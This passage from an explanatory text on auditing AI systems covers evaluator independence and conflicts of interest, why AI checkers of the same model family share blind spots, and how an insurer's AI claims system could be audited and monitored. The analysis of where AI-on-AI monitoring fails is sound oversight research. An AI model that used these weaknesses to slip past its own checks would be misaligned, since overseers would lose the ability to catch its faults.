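A company can also respond to a critical auditor by hiring a different one. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round under the EU's Digital Services Act, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duty to manage risks to society. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the European Commission's unfinished investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

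The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that X was looking for a milder report, since companies change auditors for many reasons and other EU rules require them to do so periodically. Albert notes, however, that BDO belonged to an industry group that told auditors in its guidance to withhold conclusions, in many cases, on matters under investigation, so X could have predicted the result. In a case unrelated to X, the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence. A simple reform would be to require the regulator's consent before a company can dismiss an auditor after a negative conclusion.

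### The dispute over AI evaluators

The same problem arises for the small organisations that test frontier AI models. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that "third party" may refer to a consultant hired and paid by the audited company. They compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that whether the audited party pays typically depends on whether the auditor is a public agency or a private firm.

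In September 2026, California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another creating a register of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state lawmaker behind the bills, is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

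Fathom, a nonprofit, wants a government to set safety standards and license private evaluators. A developer could choose among the licensed evaluators and, if certified, would get some protection from lawsuits. An evaluator could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standards. Supporters argue that this would separate technical judgments from politics and that competition would encourage better tests.

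Scholl replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that evaluators would compete to be quick and cheap. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification too, and the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were small. Scholl also argues that assigning evaluators at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

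Scholl is right about competition for clients, but evaluators could compete in other ways. Auditors in Gujarat did not choose their plants, but they could earn more by being accurate. A regulator could give more work to evaluators whose findings held up when rechecked. It would be harder to find the pool of interchangeable auditors that random assignment needs, because few teams can test whether a model would help to make a biological weapon, whereas any qualified team can measure smoke from a plant.

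In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to AI companies through donors, board members and former employees. The forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has twelve member organisations.

Evaluators themselves think independence needs rules, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum have proposed some. Their letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on AI companies to admit outside evaluators who keep full editorial control. It says the companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

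Transluce's *Governance* page dates the forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025, and describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company that provides a system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including shares in the company or its competitors.

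Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in these rules. The checklist covers whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One member of a METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own published disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

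AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by that company's rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its evaluators. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could still do the evaluation.

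A tie of this kind doesn't show that anyone softened or sharpened a finding, but in most cases readers can't check. The forum could close these gaps with little effort by asking about recent jobs and pending offers, and by treating control by a competitor like control by the company itself. Banning everyone with past ties would do more harm, because it would exclude people who have worked at AI companies, who know best where to look.

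Better disclosure doesn't settle who should pay for evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* considers charitable donations too small and unpredictable, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A common fund would weaken the financial link between a company and its evaluator. But if the industry also decided who received the money, evaluators would have reason not to annoy the industry as a whole. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, selecting evaluators and paying them as separate steps, which would let a regulator choose the evaluators even if companies provided the money.

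Even an independently funded evaluator depends on the developer for access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators who want access again therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal right of access could remove this pressure, but AEF-1 can't, because it binds only evaluators.

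In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff may stop criticising them. Edwards also expects redactions to be a political and commercial question.

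*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to prevent such familiarity, and warns that a company's control over the evaluators' notes could damage their independence. However, with rotation, each new team must learn the system again. A compromise might be to keep some of the team each year and let an outside arbiter, such as a regulator, rule on disputed redactions.

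### When one AI system helps to audit another

Two language models tend to misread the same hard letters, as noted earlier, so an auditor with no financial ties may still share the system's blind spots if an AI model does the checking. Suppose that the system and the AI checker each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

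chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, three times as many as at zero correlation. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20%, so the checker catches nothing the other missed.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent checkers that n correlated ones are worth:

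n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the checkers' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, three checkers are worth 1.5 independent ones and nine are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two, because n checkers with correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. In one experiment, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading generated text, so the figure may not hold for audits.

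The limit of two applies to the average of the checkers' verdicts. The chance that all of them miss a fault depends on why their misses coincide. Suppose there are 900 faults. Every model in a family misses the same 100, and each independently misses 10% of the other 800. Each model then misses 180 faults, or 20%, and any two both miss 108, or 12%. Adding a third model reduces the number missed by all to about 101, and adding more models can't reduce it below 100. If the first model were instead paired with a single checker that also missed 20% of the faults, but independently, both would miss only 36.

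The same 20% and 12% could arise if faults varied in difficulty but none was certain to escape every model. In one such case, ten models together would miss only about 3% of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that results from pairs of checkers can't distinguish these situations, so an auditor would need to test at least three checkers together.

They also grade an audit's independence on who controls the auditor, what components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor would score zero if it used the company's model to check the company's account of itself. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the auditor can't assume that model differs from the one doing the checking.

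Ghanem and Al-Bander compared arrangements by calculating the chance that an audit would catch and report a fault the system had missed. The table gives this chance for the type of fault each arrangement handles worst.

| Arrangement | Chance of catching and reporting the fault |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 8.9% |
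| Internal team, different AI and a rule-based checker, protected hardware | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different AI and a rule-based checker, protected hardware | 77.3% |

These percentages come from assumed values, not from tests of real audits. For example, the calculation assumes that 90% of a same-family checker's misses share a cause with the system's, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds while an outside firm reports 90%. With these values, the first arrangement catches and reports 5.9% of the faults that ordinary logs can reveal, but other plausible values give 2% to 16%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the rule-based checker helps only with the faults it was built to catch. The 0% depends instead on the assumption that ordinary logs never reveal certain faults, such as an operator rewriting the log.

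The two formulas, by contrast, are algebra and hold for any correlation the auditor enters. The table is a reason to ask an outside firm which model it uses, but not to expect a sixfold improvement from an internal team that uses a different model.

The auditor of the claims system can measure the correlation between AI checkers' misses instead of assuming it. Suppose the auditor plants 200 known breaches, and two checkers each miss 40 of them. If their misses were independent, they would have about 8 in common. If they have 24 in common, the correlation is 0.5, and the auditor should give little weight to the checkers' agreement and have people check more of the decisions. The test measures the correlation only for the kinds of breach that somebody thought to plant.

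## Writing the opinion and keeping it valid

After the tests, the auditor of the claims system has a file of errors, estimates and gaps in the evidence. Few policyholders or regulators could use that file, so the auditor has to reduce it to a short statement on each claim and say how long readers may rely on each statement.

### From findings to a conclusion

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, auditors collect every error they find unless it is clearly trivial. They add the errors from items checked in full to the errors projected from samples, and compare the total with the materiality threshold.

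Suppose the insurer's scanner dropped the last page of every letter for three days in August, which affected 800 claims. Assessors judge all 800 decisions and find 120 breaches of the policy terms, none involving a refusal of urgent treatment. The auditor also draws 313 of the other 99,200 decisions at random. The assessors find one breach in this sample, and the insurer can't produce the doctor's letter for one other decision in it.

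If the missing letter counts as a breach, the sample contains two. The upper bound is then just under 2% of 99,200, or about 1,980 breaches, and the 120 from August bring it to 2,100, above the 2,000 that Claim A allows. The PCAOB lets an auditor leave a missing document unexamined if counting it as an error wouldn't change the conclusion. Here it would, so the auditor asks the doctor for a copy, and the decision turns out to be sound. With one breach in the sample, the upper bound falls to 1.5%, or about 1,500 breaches, and adding the 120 gives about 1,620, which supports Claim A. The best estimate is much lower, about 440 breaches (320 plus the 120).

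The auditor can't assume that the August fault was isolated. They might compare the number of pages scanned each day with the number of forms received to see whether the scanner failed at other times.

In a financial audit, the company can correct errors before it publishes the accounts, and the auditor weighs only those that remain. The insurer can pay the 120 customers late, but it can't undo the decisions, and Claim A counts decisions before any appeal. The PCAOB also warns of companies that correct errors only when doing so raises their earnings. An insurer might similarly reverse wrongful approvals faster than wrongful refusals.

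### The forms an opinion can take

An unmodified, or "clean", opinion states that the claim is right in every material respect. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out three alternatives, and the choice between them depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the problem is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if, for example, it goes beyond specific items or affects a substantial proportion of the accounts.

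An auditor gives a qualified opinion when the problem is material but not pervasive. If a company has overstated its inventory and nothing else, the auditor writes that the accounts are right "except for the effects" of that error. If the auditor couldn't count the inventory, the wording becomes "except for the possible effects". In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are wrong and that the errors are both material and pervasive. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, because evidence is missing and the accounts could contain errors of that kind. The auditor then can't write that they audited the accounts, only that the company engaged them to do so.

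American actuaries have their own categories for opinions on reserves, which insurance regulators introduced in the mid-1970s after several insurers became insolvent. The current categories are in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss* (2024). The table compares them with financial auditors' opinions and the conclusions in Europe's platform audits.

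| Finding | Financial audit | Actuarial opinion on a reserve | Platform audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | Unmodified | Reasonable | Positive, or positive with comments |
| One part is materially wrong | Qualified | Inadequate or excessive, if the total is outside the reasonable range | Negative |
| The claim is wrong throughout | Adverse | Inadequate or excessive | Negative |
| Evidence is missing for one part | Qualified | Qualified | No conclusion on that part, with reasons |
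| Evidence is missing throughout | Disclaimer | No opinion | No conclusion, with reasons |

The actuarial categories show whether a reserve is too low or too high. An actuary who finds a reserve inadequate should also state the smallest reasonable amount, and one who finds it excessive should state the largest.

Actuaries must also report whether there is a significant risk that claims will exceed the reserve by more than a materiality threshold. Suppose the actuary considers any estimate from $79 million to $132 million reasonable, so the $97 million reserve from earlier passes. If the threshold is $10 million, the actuary checks whether $107 million is also within that range. Because it is, the actuary reports a significant risk alongside the favourable opinion. This suits model outputs better than a clean opinion alone, because readers learn that the figure is acceptable but could easily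 prove too low.

The European rules have no named category for missing evidence. The European Commission reserves "negative" for cases where the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform broke a rule. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, shows the confusion this can cause. BDO could not test ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, and said its opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". It called the opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" but explained, in the language of a disclaimer, that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion.

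Someone who sees only the word "negative" will probably think BDO found violations. KPMG's negative conclusions on TikTok, described earlier, could be misread the same way. A fourth label for missing evidence would let auditors admit what they don't know without appearing to accuse the platform.

### The opinion on the claims system

The auditor could try to give a single opinion on whether the claims system is reliable. They would then have to disclaim it because of Claim B, and the IAASB does not allow an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole to add a clean opinion on one part of them. It does allow a clean opinion on a company's financial position next to a disclaimer on the year's results, since neither covers the whole. The auditor should therefore report on each claim separately and give no verdict on the system in general. The opinion on Claim A might read:

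> In the auditor's opinion, at most 2% of the 100,000 decisions that the claims system made between 1 January and 31 December breached the terms of the customer's policy. The best estimate is 440 breaches, with an upper limit of 1,620 at 95% confidence. More than a quarter of the estimated breaches occurred during three days in August, when a scanner fault affected 800 claims.

The last sentence discloses the bad period separately, just as the European Commission requires auditors to document any limited period in which a platform broke a rule.

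For Claim B, the auditor has too little evidence. One of the IAASB's examples of such a case fits it closely: direct tests alone are not sufficient, and the company's controls are not effective. The auditor would write:

> The auditor does not express an opinion on whether the system wrongly refused urgent treatment in fewer than 1 decision in 100,000. Supporting that claim by sampling would take about 300,000 decisions without an error, and the system made only 100,000. The insurer's controls do not provide the missing evidence, because nurses reviewed only refusals whose letters mentioned an emergency.

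If the auditor carried out the reverse stress test described earlier, they could add a conclusion that depends on a named model of how the rare failures arise:

> The tests support Claim B at a confidence level of 95% if all wrongful refusals of urgent treatment come from letters that describe an urgent illness without the usual emergency words, and if at most 500 claims a year have such letters. The system made no wrongful refusals in 1,500 tests with such letters, and the auditor wrote about 1,000 of those letters. The auditor has not established that all wrongful refusals come from letters of this kind.

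Actuaries do something similar when a company can't tell them the basis for a reserve, such as whether it allowed for interest. The actuary assumes a basis and discloses it. But a conditional conclusion is easy to misread. The IAASB rejects the phrase "subject to" in qualified opinions as not clear or forceful enough. It also generally bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion from describing other important parts of the audit, because that could make the accounts look more credible than they are. A count of 1,500 successful tests could have the same effect. The disclaimer should therefore come first, then the condition, then the result. A regulator with independent evidence about where such failures occur could use the conditional conclusion, but most policyholders should stop at the disclaimer.

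### What readers expect

The insurer's marketing department might summarise the same audit like this:

> The claims system has passed an independent audit. It was right in 99.9% of more than 1,800 tests, and the auditor found no case in which it wrongly refused urgent treatment.

Both figures are accurate, but the 1,800 tests combine 313 randomly drawn decisions with 1,500 tests on specially chosen letters, so the 99.9% doesn't estimate anything a customer would experience. The summary omits the 800 claims from August, 15% of which the system got wrong. It also presents a disclaimer as good news, since "found no case" sounds like "there are no cases".

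The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what readers expect of an audit and what it provides. A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance only that the accounts contain no material error, but investors may take it to mean that the company is well run, free of fraud and likely to survive. A policyholder could likewise take the opinion on Claim A to mean that the system is safe, or that it will decide next year's claims equally well.

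Careful wording can narrow the gap. When the PCAOB was drafting rules for reporting that a company had fixed a material weakness in its controls, several commenters objected to the word "eliminated". According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4*, they feared readers would conclude that no deficiencies remained. Including the figure of 1,620 in the opinion on Claim A prevents a similar misreading, because a reader who sees it can't suppose that the auditor found the system faultless.

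Clear wording doesn't help when an audit fails to meet readers' reasonable expectations. Policyholders care most about refusals of urgent treatment, and an audit limited to Claim A would leave them uninformed about those refusals. To inform them, the insurer has to make Claim B auditable, perhaps with the doctors' review described earlier.

Auditors may also write for fewer people than can read their report. BDO states that only X, the European Commission and the national regulator should use its report on X, but the law requires X to publish it.

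### How long an opinion lasts

An audit opinion covers a stated period or date, but readers mostly want to know about the present. BDO warns that a platform's compliance in one period may not continue into the next, because digital services can change quickly and significantly.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019) notes that auditors may test important controls during the year even though their opinion applies to a specific later date. Auditors call the work of extending the results to that date a roll-forward. If the auditor tested the nurses' reviews in September, they should find out what has changed since then and test some reviews from the remaining months.

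Direct tests also need to cover the whole year. If the auditor drew all 313 decisions in September, the sample would miss a breach rate of 10% from October onwards. That rate would produce 2,500 breaches in the last 25,000 decisions, enough on its own to make Claim A false. The auditor could instead draw about 235 decisions from the first nine months and 78 from the last three.

Events between the year end and the date of the auditor's report may also affect the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2801* distinguishes events that provide evidence about conditions at the year end from events that reflect new conditions. If a customer goes bankrupt in January after a long decline, the debt was already doubtful in December, and the company should adjust its accounts. The company does not adjust the figures if the customer is ruined by a fire in January, though it may need to disclose the loss.

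For the claims system, a court might rule in January that the insurer had misread a clause in last year's policies. Some of last year's refusals would then have been breaches when they were made, and the auditor would have to count them. If the supplier replaces the language model in January, last year's count stays the same, but the auditor should mention the change because readers might otherwise apply the opinion to the new model.

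Auditors generally stop monitoring events after they sign the report. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, which applied until the end of 2016, they had no responsibility to keep informed of later events. But they may learn of something that was already true when they signed and might have led them to revise the report. American standards call this a subsequently discovered fact, according to O'Reilly's *AU-C 560 Subsequent Events and Subsequently Discovered Facts*. For example, they might learn from an email in March that the insurer had left 2,000 refused claims out of its log.

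These rules work well for accounts, since last year's profit doesn't change after the year ends, but less well for a system that will decide another 8,000 claims next month.

Actuaries keep back-testing an estimate after signing it. In the earlier example, the insurer expected to pay $16.8 million over the next year on year two's claims, or $4.2 million a quarter if payments are even. If it pays $6 million in the first quarter, a few large settlements may have come early. If it pays $6 million again in the second, the actuary should reconsider the growth factor behind the reserve without waiting for the next annual valuation. The insurer can monitor the claims system's breach rate in much the same way.

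### Conditions and a trigger for reopening the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI audit should list the conditions on which its conclusions rest, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower grade until somebody reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

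The auditor of the claims system could write that readers may treat the opinion on Claim A as evidence about later decisions for up to 12 months, provided that:

- digital fingerprints show the same model, instructions and policy documents
- the insurer uses the system only for the kinds of claim that the audit covered
- the quality team still checks decisions before they go out
- a monthly test of 1,000 randomly drawn decisions finds fewer than a stated number of breaches

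The auditor can choose that number by assuming the true breach rate is exactly 2%, the highest Claim A allows. On average, 1,000 decisions would contain 20 breaches, but the count would typically vary by 4 or 5 through chance. The probability of k or more breaches comes from the same binomial formula as the sample sizes in earlier sections. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform.

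| Breaches that reopen the audit | Chance of a false alarm in one month, at a 2% rate | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of an alarm in one month, at a 3% rate | Chance of an alarm in one month, at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 15% | 87% | 85% | over 99% |
| 29 or more | 3.3% | 33% | 60% | 97% |
| 33 or more | 0.4% | 5% | 31% | 89% |

A trigger of 25 would almost certainly reopen the audit at least once a year when nothing had changed, and people would soon learn to ignore it. A trigger of 29 has a one in three chance of a false alarm over 12 months, even though the chance in any single month is small. For a formal reopening, 33 seems the best of these. It would usually catch a rise to 4% in the first month, though a rise to 3% would take about three months on average. A sequential test, which accumulates evidence from month to month, could detect the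 smaller rise sooner.

The insurer should also investigate well before the count reaches 33. The auditor's best estimate for the year was 0.44%, and at that rate only about 1.5% of months would have 10 or more breaches. A count of 10 therefore suggests that something has changed, even though it doesn't cast doubt on Claim A.

A monthly sample of this size can't monitor Claim B, so the insurer has to rely on complaints, appeals and the nurses to reveal a wrongful refusal of urgent treatment. A single confirmed case should start an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the long-run rate is too high, because even a system that averages one such failure per 200,000 decisions has a 39% chance of at least one in a year.

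### Updates, new uses and continuous auditing

If the opinion were valid only while the model stayed the same, it would lapse at every update, however small. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should count as material. For reserves, the Actuarial Standards Board does not treat feeding another year's data into the same method as a change of method, but an actuary who switches to a different method must disclose the switch if it is likely to have a material effect on the estimate. This distinction is workable there but doesn't carry over well to language models, because further training on new data can change how a model treats letters of any kind.

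The insurer can measure the effect of an update instead. It runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims, applies the quality team's checks to both sets of decisions, and has the assessors judge only the decisions that differ. Suppose 20 differ, and the new version is wrong in 17 of them and the old version in the other 3. The update has added 14 breaches per 1,000 decisions, or 1.4 percentage points. The opinion's upper limit of 1.6% would rise to about 3%, so the opinion should lapse. The comparison doesn't show how the new version will handle letters unlike those in the sample, and small differences may be due to chance.

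Changes in use are harder to notice, because the software may stay the same. The insurer might start using the system for dental claims, or doctors might start writing their letters with AI. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users also adapt to a system's outputs and invent uses that its developers never intended. They propose treating an audit as continuous statistical monitoring, in which the auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that a deployed system violates a stated limit. They note that this is difficult because the correct answer may arrive late or never, as with a refused scan, and because an automated filter that selects cases for the audit can make mistakes.

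Brundage and colleagues suggest basing how often each thing is checked on how fast it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and model behaviour. The European platform audits are much slower. Each audit period must start where the last one ended, so every month is covered, but a fault that arises just after a period ends may not appear in an audit report for more than a year.

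Continuous checks cost much more than annual ones. For frontier developers, the highest AI Assurance Levels would cost several million dollars a year, by the rough estimates given earlier. For the claims system, having two assessors spend 15 minutes each on 1,000 decisions a month takes 6,000 hours a year, the work of more than three full-time people, compared with about 157 hours for the annual sample of 313. Testing quarterly instead of monthly would cut the monitoring hours by two thirds but could leave a faulty system running for three months before anyone tested it. Comparing fingerprints costs almost nothing and can be done every night.

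To stay independent, the auditor should leave the monthly test to the insurer's own assessors and re-judge a random fifth of their decisions, as the technicians did with pollution readings in Gujarat. At 200 decisions a month, this would take the auditor's two assessors about 100 hours.
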